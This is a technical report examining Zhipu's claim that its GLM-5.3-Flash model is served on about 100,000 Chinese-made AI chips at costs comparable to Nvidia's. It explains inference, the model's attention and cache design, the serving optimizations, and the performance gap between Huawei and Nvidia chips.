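# Serving GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 Chinese-made chips

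## What Zhipu announced in August 2026

GLM-5.3-Flash is a large language model that Zhipu, a Beijing company, released on 26 August 2026 for anyone to download and run. Zhipu said it had handled every request to the model on about 100,000 AI chips from Chinese vendors, and that processing a given amount of text cost about as much as on mainstream chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China. If Zhipu is right, Chinese companies need those chips less than US policymakers assume, at least for running models like this one. But Zhipu published few figures that outsiders could use to check its claims.

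Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM series of language models. It publishes many of them as open models, releasing their weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). The US government put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, according to *GLM-5*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. American firms need a licence to sell controlled technology to anyone on that list, which leaves Zhipu without legal access to Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The company's legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Pops After Chinese Startup Launches New Foundation Model* reported that they rose 235 percent in the first five weeks. As a listed company without legal access to Nvidia's better chips, Zhipu has an obvious interest in making Chinese ones look good, which matters when it is the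 only source for a claim.

### An anonymous test, then a name

On 20 August a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and on OpenCode, a coding tool that lets users choose among models. Its maker stayed anonymous. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), OpenCode announced that the model would be free for a week with a "near-unlimited" quota, and that the provider had prepared capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. Language models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

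Developers immediately began guessing who had made Ox Alpha. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* lists the clues that pointed to Zhipu: the model split text into tokens the way Zhipu's models do, handled video similarly, and gave some nearly identical answers. Zhipu had also done this before, in February, when it put an early version of GLM-5 on OpenRouter under the name Pony Alpha. That model processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day. The other main suspect was DeepSeek, a rival Chinese laboratory.

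Ox Alpha's traffic was far larger. By 25 August OpenRouter's seven-day count was about 23.2 trillion tokens, twice the 11.6 trillion of the next model, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. 证券时报's *智谱GLM：AI在十万卡国产集群上自建推理系统 两周推理吞吐大幅提升* reports Zhipu's own total for both platforms as 62 trillion tokens over six days. The OpenRouter figure is better evidence because OpenRouter counted the tokens itself. Neither figure shows how many people used the model or how often it succeeded at its task, and free tokens attract people who would never have paid for them.

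Some coverage mistook the capacity on offer for actual traffic. 龙 wrote in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验* that the Chinese chips had carried 100 trillion tokens a day. The traffic was 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 10 trillion a day. Nobody has shown that the cluster could have handled 100 trillion a day.

Late on 26 August Zhipu identified Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash. It put the weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. The announcement that evening, which 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash*, reproduced at length, described the test as the company's first attempt to serve heavy traffic from a large cluster of Chinese chips. On 27 August Zhipu confirmed a number to the business news outlet Yicai: 100,000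 domestic chips carried all of the model's online traffic, including the anonymous test, as 吕 (2026), in *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量*, reported. (Zhipu's English documentation has only "tens of thousands", one of several reasons why people dispute the figure.)

Zhipu has since stood by its account. On 17 September its chief scientist, Tang Jie, wrote on X that Chinese chips were carrying all of the model's production traffic two weeks after first running it, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*. A day later Zhipu launched GLM-5.3-FlashX, a faster version that writes up to 200 tokens a second. The company again said that the computing base was 100,000 domestic chips, 凤凰网科技 reported in *智谱GLM-5.3-FlashX模型上线* (2026).

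### The model

GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but it uses only 18 billion of them, called its active parameters, for any one token. The subset varies from token to token, so the model can store a great deal while doing comparatively little work per token. It accepts text, images and video, and writes text. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is one million tokens, enough for several long books.

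On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from a range of tests, the model scored 57 in August, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 from the American company Anthropic. It ranked tenth, according to a CNBC report that All About Industries cites. On Zhipu's own coding benchmark, it scored 29.0, compared with 29.5 for Opus 4.8. Zhipu charges about a fortieth of Anthropic's price during its launch discount.

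Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* now lists a score of 28 for the model, lower than its August score. The August score came from version 4.1.1 of the index and the current one from version 5.0.2, which uses harder tests, so the two can't be compared. The larger GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released two days before Ox Alpha appeared, went from 60 to 32 in the same change, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*.

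### How a chip answers a request

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia calls its AI chips GPUs, and Chinese sources usually call one unit a "card". *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the core of Huawei's Ascend chips as having one unit for multiplying tables, another for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and an engine that moves data in and out of memory.

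Zhipu's claim is about inference, also called serving, which means running a finished model to answer users. Companies also use these chips for training, which computes a model's parameters from data and needs many chips working in sync.

Suppose a user pastes in a 10,000-token report and asks for a summary, which comes to 500 tokens. The chip first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. All 10,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel. It stores intermediate results for every token in the KV (key-value) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text.

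The next stage, decode, writes the answer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to produce them one at a time, and a 500-token summary takes about 500 rounds. In each round, the chip fetches the active parameters and what it needs from the KV cache, then does a fairly small amount of arithmetic.

How long a round takes depends mostly on the memory. The strongest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that determine how much data the chip can hold and how fast it can read that data. One example of a Chinese-made chip is Hygon's K100 AI, which performs 196 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, holds 64 gigabytes and reads 896 gigabytes a second, according to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). Zhipu has not said whether it uses this chip.

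GLM-5.3-Flash needs about 36 billion operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each active parameter. If one K100 AI could hold the whole model at one byte per parameter, it could do that arithmetic in about 0.2 milliseconds. But reading the 18 gigabytes of active parameters would take 20 milliseconds, about a hundred times as long, so the arithmetic units would be idle for most of each round.

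| Work for one imaginary K100 AI | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill of 10,000 tokens | 1.8 seconds | up to 0.36 seconds |
| Decode, one token for one user | 0.0002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Decode, one token for each of 256 users | 0.05 seconds | up to 0.36 seconds |

These are best-case times that assume the chip reaches its full rated speed and leave out the KV cache and some of the arithmetic. Still, they show that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for many tokens, and that memory limits the speed of decode. Our user would wait about two seconds for the chip to read 10,000 tokens and then ten seconds for it to write 500.

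Operators make decode more efficient by processing many users' requests together. With 256 requests in one batch, the chip reads at most the full 320 gigabytes of parameters to produce 256 tokens, or 1.4 milliseconds of reading per token. KV caches limit this gain somewhat. All requests share the parameters, but each conversation has its own cache, which takes up memory and has to be read in every round. Limited memory capacity therefore restricts how many long conversations a chip can handle at once, and low bandwidth slows them down. Zhipu wrote in the *GLM-5.3-Flash* documentation that its chips are "primarily constrained by memory capacity and bandwidth", above all with contexts of up to a million tokens.

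One remedy is quantization, which means storing numbers in fewer bits. GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 640 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 320 gigabytes at 8 bits. Using 8 bits also halves the time it takes to read the parameters, but loses some precision. Zhipu uses a scheme called W8A8, which uses 8 bits for both the weights and the activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs). The company also designed the model to need a smaller KV cache than its predecessor.

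Even at 8 bits, the model would fill five K100 AI cards and leave no room for the cache. Eight cards would leave 192 gigabytes for it. Operators therefore split a large model over several chips, which exchange results over fast links while they work on the same token. Chips linked this way to work on one job form a cluster. A single request needs far fewer than 100,000 chips, so an inference service of that size can run as many smaller groups, each serving different users.

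How close a chip comes to its rated speed depends on its software. In *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026), an AI agent tuned the software that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model about the same size as GLM-5.3-Flash, on K100 AI cards. With one user and a context of 128,000 tokens, the tuning cut the time per output token from 112.70 to 42.57 milliseconds, which raised the speed from about 9 tokens a second to more than 23. But the baseline was the first version that worked correctly, and first versions tend to be slow, which makes the gain look larger. The same caution applies to any speed-up that a company measures against its own early version, including Zhipu's.

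Without a breakdown into input, output and cached tokens, the total of 62 trillion is a poor measure of how hard the chips worked. When Artificial Analysis ran the model through the current version of its index, the model processed 9.74 billion input tokens and generated 124 million output tokens, a ratio of about 79 to 1. Much of that input probably comes from agents, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps and send it the whole history again at each step. The operator can then reuse the stored KV cache and skip most of the prefill. Many of Ox Alpha's users came through a coding tool, so their traffic may well have looked similar. In that case, most of the 62 trillion tokens were input, and a good share of them may have come from a cache.

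### What Zhipu claimed, and what it left out

Zhipu's announcement contains several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

The first claim is that Chinese chips carried all of the traffic. This can only refer to Zhipu's own service, during the anonymous test and after the launch, because the weights are open and other companies now run the model on whatever hardware they like. Artificial Analysis lists more than 20 providers, including the American firms Baseten and CoreWeave. A chip counts as Chinese here if a Chinese vendor sells it, though a foreign factory may have made its processor or memory. Users can't check whether Chinese chips carried all of the traffic, because they see only the text that comes back.

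The 100,000 chips could be those that Zhipu owned, rented, had available for a busy hour, or was using for this one model. The cost of the operation depends heavily on which of these Zhipu meant. Even if the number was too high, all the traffic could still have run on Chinese hardware.

Zhipu wrote that it had tripled the performance of its service over an initial baseline on the same hardware. It did not give the baseline, so readers cannot convert the tripling into a speed. Its boldest claim was that it had reached "hardware efficiency and per-token cost comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". Cost per token here means what the operator spends on hardware, power and operation for each token it serves, not the price it charges users. Zhipu did not say which Nvidia chip it meant. "Mainstream" could cover several generations with very different speeds, and Nvidia's chips also cost different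 amounts in different places.

Other omissions make Zhipu's claims harder to judge. The company did not name the vendor or vendors of the chips. The software engineer Martin Alderson pointed out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that it also published no figures for power or throughput, the number of tokens that a chip or a server processes per second. Those figures, together with the price of the chips, would be enough for a rough estimate of the cost per token.

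Zhipu also did not say which chips it used to train the model. Its documentation mentions a training corpus of 30 trillion tokens of text and other media, and describes in some detail the limits of the chips used to serve the model.

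## Zhipu's case that model and software can make up for weaker chips

Zhipu acknowledges in its *GLM-5.3-Flash* documentation that the computing power and memory of each chip are "relatively limited". To compensate, it designed a model that needs less memory, then wrote serving software that uses the available memory sparingly. The idea is sound within limits, because a chip that reads from memory half as fast as a better one generates answers just as quickly if it has half as much to read.

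In its Chinese announcement of *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Zhipu said its software uses extra computing to save memory bandwidth and extra communication between chips to save memory capacity.

### A model with less to store and read

A language model is a stack of layers. In a step called attention, a layer draws on information from earlier tokens. For every token, the layer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. The KV cache stores these keys and values so the chip doesn't have to recompute them. When the model generates the next token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and blends their values according to how well the keys match. With standard attention, the chip therefore has to read the whole cache for each new token.

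None of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash works this way. 34 use linear attention and 11 use sparse attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of numbers of fixed size, called the state. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, give the update rule for a simple relative of it:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here S is the state, and k and v are the key and value of token t. The model multiplies v by k to get a table the same size as the state, then adds it to the state. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, so the contribution of older tokens gradually fades. To get an output, the model multiplies the state by the query. The state takes up the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after ten.

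GLM-5.3-Flash uses a more elaborate version called Kimi Delta Attention, named after the Kimi models of the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Before it writes a new value, it erases part of what the state holds under that key, and different parts of the state fade at different rates. In notes on Kimi Linear, the model that introduced the method, jianyuh (2025) reports that it shrinks the KV cache by up to 75 percent and raises decoding throughput sixfold at a million tokens. The 75 percent reduction comes from using the new method in three of every four layers, which then have no growing cache.

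Linear attention is weak at exact recall because its state blends everything it takes in. A running average of a million numbers takes almost no space, but nobody can recover the fifth number from it. The state keeps more information than an average, but it can still lose details a programmer needs, such as the exact name of a variable 200,000 tokens back.

The 11 sparse-attention layers are there for such cases. They keep the keys and values of every token, but a small component called the indexer scores each earlier token, and the layer reads only those with the highest scores. In GLM-5, an earlier Zhipu model with the same kind of attention, the indexer picked 2,048 tokens, which would be about 0.2 percent of a million-token context.

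Sparse attention saves bandwidth and arithmetic but very little memory capacity, because the full cache must be kept in case the next token needs entries that this one didn't. For the larger GLM-5.3, the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, moved most of the cache off the AI chip. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes keeping the cache in the server's ordinary memory, with a buffer on the chip for about twice as many tokens as the indexer selects. Zhipu does not list this among its own techniques.

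The indexer has to score every earlier token, so it also needs its own cache of index vectors, which grows with the conversation. IndexPool, which Zhipu introduced with this model, replaces every four of these vectors with their weighted average. A million tokens then need 250,000 index vectors, and the indexer has a quarter as many to read and compare. This presumably makes it less precise, since an important token can get lost in an average with three unimportant ones.

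Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash cuts attention computation by a factor of 3.01 and the KV cache by a factor of 4.44 compared with GLM-5.3. These are averages per layer (and for the computation, per attention head), and GLM-5.3-Flash also has fewer layers. Vultr, a cloud company that hosts both models, lists 78 layers for GLM-5.3. If that is correct, the whole model's KV cache is about 7.7 times smaller.

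Zhipu admits that two rival open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still do slightly better on cache size. That comparison is also per layer, and Kimi K3 is a far bigger model, with 69 linear-attention layers and 24 others according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang. With 93 layers to GLM-5.3-Flash's 45, its total cache per token should be nearly twice as large. The comparison with DeepSeek's model weakens Zhipu's case more. Zhipu's design is good, but DeepSeek's model is about the same size, uses less cache, and can be run by anybody on the same chips.

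The rest of the model is also lean. GLM-4.5, Zhipu's 2025 model, had 355 billion parameters in 92 layers and used 32 billion of them for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash has nearly as many parameters, but about half the layers and just over half the active parameters. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released a couple of months before GLM-5.3-Flash, had 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active.

Shrinking a model usually makes it worse, so Zhipu's case depends on the smaller model still performing well. GLM-5.3-Flash needs less than half the memory of GLM-5.2, yet beats it on all six coding and agent benchmarks that Zhipu reports, including DeepSWE (63.4 against 46.2) and AutomationBench (48.8 against 26.2). No serving optimization comes close to that improvement, and the memory saving applies on any chip.

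### How the cache limits the batch

A small example shows why Zhipu worked so hard on the cache. Suppose each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, an illustrative figure since Zhipu hasn't said how much its chips have. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 320 gigabytes, so they need at least four chips. Four chips have 384 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 64 for everything else, including the cache, or about 16 per chip.

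Generating a token for a single user still requires reading 18 gigabytes, and batching reduces the reading per token only slowly at first. According to vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash*, the model sends each token through 8 of 288 "experts", which are blocks of parameters within a layer. Two users' tokens mostly need different experts, so each user added to a small batch adds a lot of reading. Batching greatly reduces the reading per token only when the batch is large enough that most experts are already in use.

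The batch size depends on how many conversations fit in the leftover memory. GLM-5.3's cache takes about 48.4 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, according to *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026). A 100,000-token conversation, which is normal for a coding agent, would therefore need about 4.8 gigabytes. If GLM-5.3-Flash's cache is 7.7 times smaller, the same conversation needs about 0.63 gigabytes.

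How the chips share the cache matters just as much. In some common set-ups, every chip keeps a complete copy, so the four chips can hold no more conversations than one.

| What each of the four chips stores | Conversations that fit | Weights read per round | Weights read per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full copy of a cache as large as GLM-5.3's | 3 | 35 GB | 12 GB |
| Full copy of GLM-5.3-Flash's cache | 25 | 166 GB | 6.7 GB |
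| A quarter of GLM-5.3-Flash's cache | 101 | 302 GB | 3.0 GB |

The table's figures are based on routing tokens to experts at random. A real service would fit fewer conversations than the table shows, because it also needs room for the linear-attention layers' states and working memory, and the actual 8-bit model file is slightly larger than 320 gigabytes. The direction is still clear enough. With a smaller cache and no duplicates, the same chips read about a quarter as much per token.

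Batching makes tokens cheaper but slows each user's answer. The third column shows that a round with 101 users requires almost nine times as much reading as a round with three, so each user waits longer for the next token.

### The serving software

Zhipu built its inference engine on SGLang, an open-source program that already handles the generic parts of the job, such as queuing requests and tracking caches. Zhipu had to add the parts that depend on its model and its chips.

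**Tensor parallelism** divides one large multiplication among several chips and then combines their results. Each chip stores only part of the weights, which saves memory, and the chips read their parts at the same time, which adds up their bandwidth. But the chips have to communicate to combine results, which happens twice in every layer according to llm-d, an open-source project for serving models on clusters. That makes 184 exchanges per token for GLM-4.5, which has 92 layers, but only 90 for a model with 45, which is another benefit of having fewer layers. Zhipu keeps these exchanges within a node (a single server), where the links between chips are usually fastest.

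Zhipu also uses the method selectively. Its documentation mentions it for linear attention and for the "LM head", the last step, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Linear attention has many heads, each with its own state, so each of eight chips can hold an eighth of the states. But the sparse layers compress each token's keys and values into a single vector that all the heads share, so splitting up the heads doesn't split the cache. Eight chips would hold eight copies, as llm-d points out. For long prompts on Nvidia chips, SGLang's *GLM-5.3-Flash* guide similarly splits the linear layers by head and the sparse layers along the text.

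Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 loses some precision but leaves more room for the cache. On four AMD chips, vLLM had room for 14.92 million tokens of cache with 8-bit weights and 8.87 million with 16-bit weights. W8A8 also quantizes the activations to 8 bits, so the chip can multiply 8-bit numbers directly, which most AI chips do faster than 16-bit multiplication.

Zhipu also shrinks the cache by mixing INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), FP8 (8-bit numbers with a floating decimal point) and BF16 (a 16-bit format). For comparison, according to SGLang's guide, an FP8 cache on Nvidia's GB300 held about 1.8 times as many tokens as a BF16 cache in the same space, and the model did about equally well with either on a set of school maths problems.

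Zhipu hasn't published which data gets which format. One good reason to mix formats is that rounding does more harm in some places than others. If the chip rounds one token's entry in an ordinary cache, the error stays in that entry. But each linear-attention state feeds into the next, so rounding errors can build up over a long answer, as Liou and colleagues explain. My guess is that the states get more bits than the rest.

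**ReplaySSM.** Linear attention saves memory capacity, but it creates a problem for chips with low bandwidth, because in every round the chip has to read each conversation's whole state, change it slightly, and write it back. These states are large. When SGLang's developers moved memory from states to cache on four Nvidia B300 chips, giving up 482 states made room for 3.7 million more tokens, so one conversation's states took up about as much of each chip as 7,700 tokens of cache. That is several times what a sparse layer would read if it selected 2,048 tokens, not counting the data the chip has to write back.

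Liou and colleagues measured how much this matters in another model that mixes the two kinds of layer, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. With 256 users on one B300, updating the states took more time than any other part of the work until conversations reached about 100,000 tokens. So a design meant to reduce the load on memory can still be slowed down by it.

ReplaySSM avoids writing the state back after every token. The chip keeps an old copy of the state, the checkpoint, and a short list of the keys, values and decay factors that have come in since. It computes each output from these, and after 16 tokens it folds the list into the checkpoint and starts a new list. Over those 16 tokens, the usual method reads and writes the state 16 times each, while ReplaySSM reads it 16 times and writes it once, which cuts the traffic roughly in half. The outputs are the same apart from tiny rounding differences.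 The method needs some extra arithmetic and a little memory for the list, but a chip usually has arithmetic capacity to spare during decode.

ReplaySSM also helps with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. When a guess is wrong, the large model has to return to its state before the error. Serving programs used to save a full copy of the state for every guessed token, but with ReplaySSM they drop the last few entries from the list. LMSYS adopted the method for Kimi K3 in July and reported that the guessed tokens needed roughly 32 times less memory.

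In tests on four models with 256 users, ReplaySSM made ordinary decoding 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast. On the two larger models, it gave about 1.8 times the throughput of vLLM's usual speculative decoding. All these tests ran on Nvidia chips, and five of the paper's seven authors work at Nvidia. Nvidia's recipe for GLM-5.3-Flash also uses ReplaySSM.

Most of the techniques on the list also speed up Nvidia's chips, which weakens Zhipu's argument, because its own chips catch up only if they gain more. They may well gain more, since saving bandwidth helps most on a chip where bandwidth is the tightest limit. But Zhipu hasn't published measurements of how much each technique contributed on its hardware.

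**Layer Split** is Zhipu's way of getting rid of duplicate caches. During the prefill of a long prompt, operators often give each chip a section of the text. The chips then exchange keys and values, so each ends up with the cache for the whole prompt. Most of that memory is idle at any given moment because, as *DualPath* (2026) explains, a layer needs only its own part of the cache during prefill.

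With Layer Split, each chip permanently stores the cache of only some layers. Shortly before the model reaches a layer, the chip that stores that layer's cache sends a copy to the others, which discard it after use. GLM-5.3-Flash has 11 layers with a growing cache, so each chip in a group of eight would store the cache of one or two of them. The method saves memory but requires more communication between chips, although much of the sending can happen while the indexer is still choosing tokens.

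openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of a technical post by Zhipu, gives results for the older GLM-5.1. Throughput rose by between 10 and 132 percent for requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, with the largest gains on the longest requests. In those tests, 90 percent of the input was already in the cache. I'd expect a smaller gain on GLM-5.3-Flash, because its cache is so much smaller that duplicates waste less memory to begin with.

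**Separate pools.** Zhipu divides its chips into three pools: one converts images and video into a form the model can process, one does prefill, and one does decode. Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, so a chip that does both is always short of one and wasting the other. The two tasks also interfere with each other. If somebody submits a 200,000-token prompt to a chip that is generating answers for 50 other people, those answers may stall until the chip has processed the prompt. *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026), a white paper from the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, adds that buying more identical chips makes the mismatch worse, because each one adds both resources whether or not the service needs them.

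Moving the image and video work elsewhere has a similar effect. According to SGLang's guide, this cut the longest pause in an answer from 5.53 to 1.79 seconds in a test with long videos on four Nvidia GB300 chips.

The separation adds network traffic, because after prefill the service has to send the finished cache and the linear-attention states to a decode chip. By my estimate, that is well over half a gigabyte for a 100,000-token conversation. The separation also requires planning, because a pool that is too large for the current mix of requests leaves chips idle.

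A cleverer serving system also has more places for bugs. Users of the earlier GLM-5 models sometimes got garbled or repetitive text when the service was busy, and Zhipu's engineers couldn't reproduce it in a standard test environment. The problem showed up only when they simulated heavy traffic, in three to five of every 10,000 requests. According to openclaweco, the main cause was that decode chips were reusing memory before the prefill chips had finished writing to it. Zhipu fixed this by making the decode side wait for confirmation.

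Outsiders have got part of this recipe working on Chinese chips, at least on a small scale. vLLM lists a tested set-up for GLM-5.3-Flash on 32 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, with W8A8 quantization, 16 chips for prefill and 16 for decode. vLLM gives no speeds for it, though, and a test on 32 chips doesn't show what would happen with thousands of times as many.

Layer Split and the separate pools both rely on moving a lot of data between chips quickly. Zhipu connected its chips with what it calls a high-bandwidth network of its own design, but its announcement doesn't give the bandwidth. This omission matters because Zhipu is using the network to make up for missing memory, and a slow network would cancel much of the benefit.

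### Help from GLM-5.3

All of these techniques need kernels, the small programs that carry out a single operation on a chip, such as one kind of multiplication. A good kernel keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy while the next data arrives from memory. Kernels for one vendor's chips generally don't run well on another's, if they run at all, and much of the published code for new models is written for Nvidia's.

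Zhipu says that an agent running on GLM-5.3 helped its engineers write and tune kernels, find bottlenecks and improve the rest of the serving software. It describes this as a feedback loop, with the model improving the system that runs the model. (Strictly speaking these are two models, as GLM-5.3 worked on the service for GLM-5.3-Flash.)

This may be the most important part of Zhipu's case in the long run. Much of Nvidia's advantage is the software that people have written for its chips over many years. If an AI agent can produce good kernels for an unfamiliar chip in days, that advantage shrinks against every Chinese vendor at once. The claim is also easy to believe, because the agent that tuned DeepSeek V4 Flash on Hygon's K100 AI cards more than doubled single-user decoding speed, and in that case the researchers published the timings.

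Zhipu hasn't published how much of the work its agent did. "Assisted engineers" could mean that the agent wrote most of the kernels or that it suggested a few improvements. Zhipu doesn't list kernel speeds before and after the agent's work, or estimate how long the engineers would have needed without it.

### The purchase of XCore Sigma

Five weeks before the release, Zhipu bought XCore Sigma (中科加禾), which specializes in this kind of software. The company came out of the compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, and Zhipu completed the purchase on 21 July 2026, according to 证券时报's *智谱1GW算力、顶尖Infra相继落子 下一代布局渐明*. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, also reported the deal, citing people familiar with the matter.

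XCore Sigma makes compilers, runtime systems and inference engines for AI chips from different vendors. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and a runtime system manages the program while it runs. A company with four kinds of chip has to do much of the work of writing kernels by hand four times, and again for every new model, unless a compiler can do it.

Software like this also makes it easier to give each chip the work that suits it. In a service with separate pools for prefill and decode, a chip with strong arithmetic and poor memory can do prefill while one with better memory does decode. Moore Threads tested this with GLM-5.2, using its own S5000 chips for prefill and a different GPU for decode. Both pools still have to store the cache in the same way, or the service has to convert it during the transfer.

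The purchase suggests that Zhipu expects to use chips from several vendors and doesn't want to depend on any one of them. It is unclear whether XCore Sigma's software was used for GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu's documentation doesn't mention it, and five weeks is a short time to build a newly acquired company's software into a service of this size.

### Three times faster than what?

Zhipu says all this work tripled "end-to-end serving performance" but doesn't define the term. It probably means that the cluster processes three times as many tokens in the same time, but it could also refer to how quickly users get their answers.

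On the natural reading of the result, Zhipu's cost per token would have fallen to roughly a third, since the chips cost the same as before and their power use probably didn't triple. With its first version, the company would have needed about three times as many chips to serve the same traffic. The result also shows that the early software left most of the chips' potential unused, which supports the general argument that people underrate Chinese chips when they judge them by their performance with immature software.

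But how close the tripling brings Zhipu to Nvidia depends on the missing baseline, the first version's throughput. If that was a tenth of a comparable Nvidia system's throughput, tripling it would reach 30 percent. If it was a third, tripling it would match the Nvidia system. Both are consistent with what Zhipu published, but only the second would support its claim to have matched Nvidia.

Gains of this size are also fairly common, including on Nvidia's chips. In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), a team from the cloud company DaoCloud describes running GLM-5.2 on 24 B300 chips. Its first attempt took nearly 40 milliseconds per output token for 16,000-token prompts, and tuning cut that to 17, a gain of about 2.3 times on some of the best hardware available. The K100 AI agent achieved about 2.6 times. These figures are for delay per token rather than total throughput, so they aren't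 directly comparable with Zhipu's.

The DaoCloud result raises another problem for Zhipu's comparison. If careful tuning doubles the speed of Nvidia's chips too, both systems should be well tuned for the comparison to be fair. Zhipu hasn't said how well tuned the Nvidia system was.

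## The case that weaker chips still cost speed and power

Better software can bring a chip closer to its rated speed but can't raise that speed, and Chinese chips are rated far below Nvidia's. Alderson made this the basis of the sceptics' technical case in August 2026. He called Zhipu's achievement impressive but expects Western companies to keep a huge advantage. He thinks the best Chinese chips will keep trailing Nvidia's because China lacks the machines that print the finest circuits. An operator can add chips until it handles the same traffic, but each answer still arrives more slowly and uses more electricity. He argues that leaner models don't change this, because they run faster on Nvidia's chips too.

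Alderson assumes that Zhipu's chips came from Huawei because he sees no other plausible vendor at that scale, but Zhipu hasn't confirmed this. If they came from another vendor, his case is probably stronger, since few people think any other Chinese vendor is ahead of Huawei. Hygon's K100 AI, for instance, reads its memory at less than a third of the speed of Huawei's 910C.

### How far apart the chips are

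The 910C was Huawei's best AI chip in 2025. The 950 series replaces it with two chips, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training.

| | Huawei 910C | Huawei 950PR | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available from | 2025 | early 2026 | due late 2026 | 2022 | second half of 2026 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | about 1,600 | 919 | 1,034 | 1,979 | 17,500 |
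| 4-bit arithmetic (same unit) | none | 1,784 | 2,007 | none | 35,000 |
| 8-bit formats | INT8 | INT8, FP8 | INT8, FP8 | INT8, FP8 | FP8 (INT8 very slow) |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 22 |
| Power | about 600 W | under 600 W | no figure | 700 W | 1,800 to 2,300 W |

The figures for the 950 series are reliable. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on such hardware, took them from Huawei's white paper, though the power figure is for a card with a slightly slower version of the 950PR. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's own table, which Wccftech reproduced. Nvidia also advertises a higher figure for inference, 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but Alderson and this report's table use the lower one. The H100's memory and power figures are Nvidia's for the server version.

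The 910C's specifications are less certain. TrendForce (2025) reported about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is consistent with Alderson's 1,600 trillion at 8 bits. Alderson lists 96 gigabytes of memory, but Tom's Hardware and the research institute Epoch AI list 128. The 600-watt figure is Alderson's own approximation. Rubin's power figure comes from AgentWiki, which is not an official source, but Alderson's estimate of about 2,000 watts falls within the range AgentWiki gives.

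On paper, the 910C does about 80 percent of an H100's arithmetic and reads memory almost as fast. Alderson says it is 60 percent as fast. That number probably comes from a report, listed in Lockwood's notes, that in DeepSeek's research the 910C reached 60 percent of an H100's inference performance. If so, the chip's speed relative to an H100 is about a quarter lower in real use than its specifications suggest.

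The gap with Nvidia's Rubin is much larger. One Rubin GPU does 8-bit arithmetic 11 times as fast as a 910C and reads memory 7 times as fast, so Alderson's "roughly 10x" is fair. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a Huawei keynote, claimed that a system of 8,192 950DT chips would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs. By Huawei's figures, then, one Rubin GPU has the computing power of about 17 950DT chips.

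### Why the gap is likely to last

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls keep them out of China, so Chinese factories have to use older machines and expose the same layer several times. This is slow, expensive and more prone to error.

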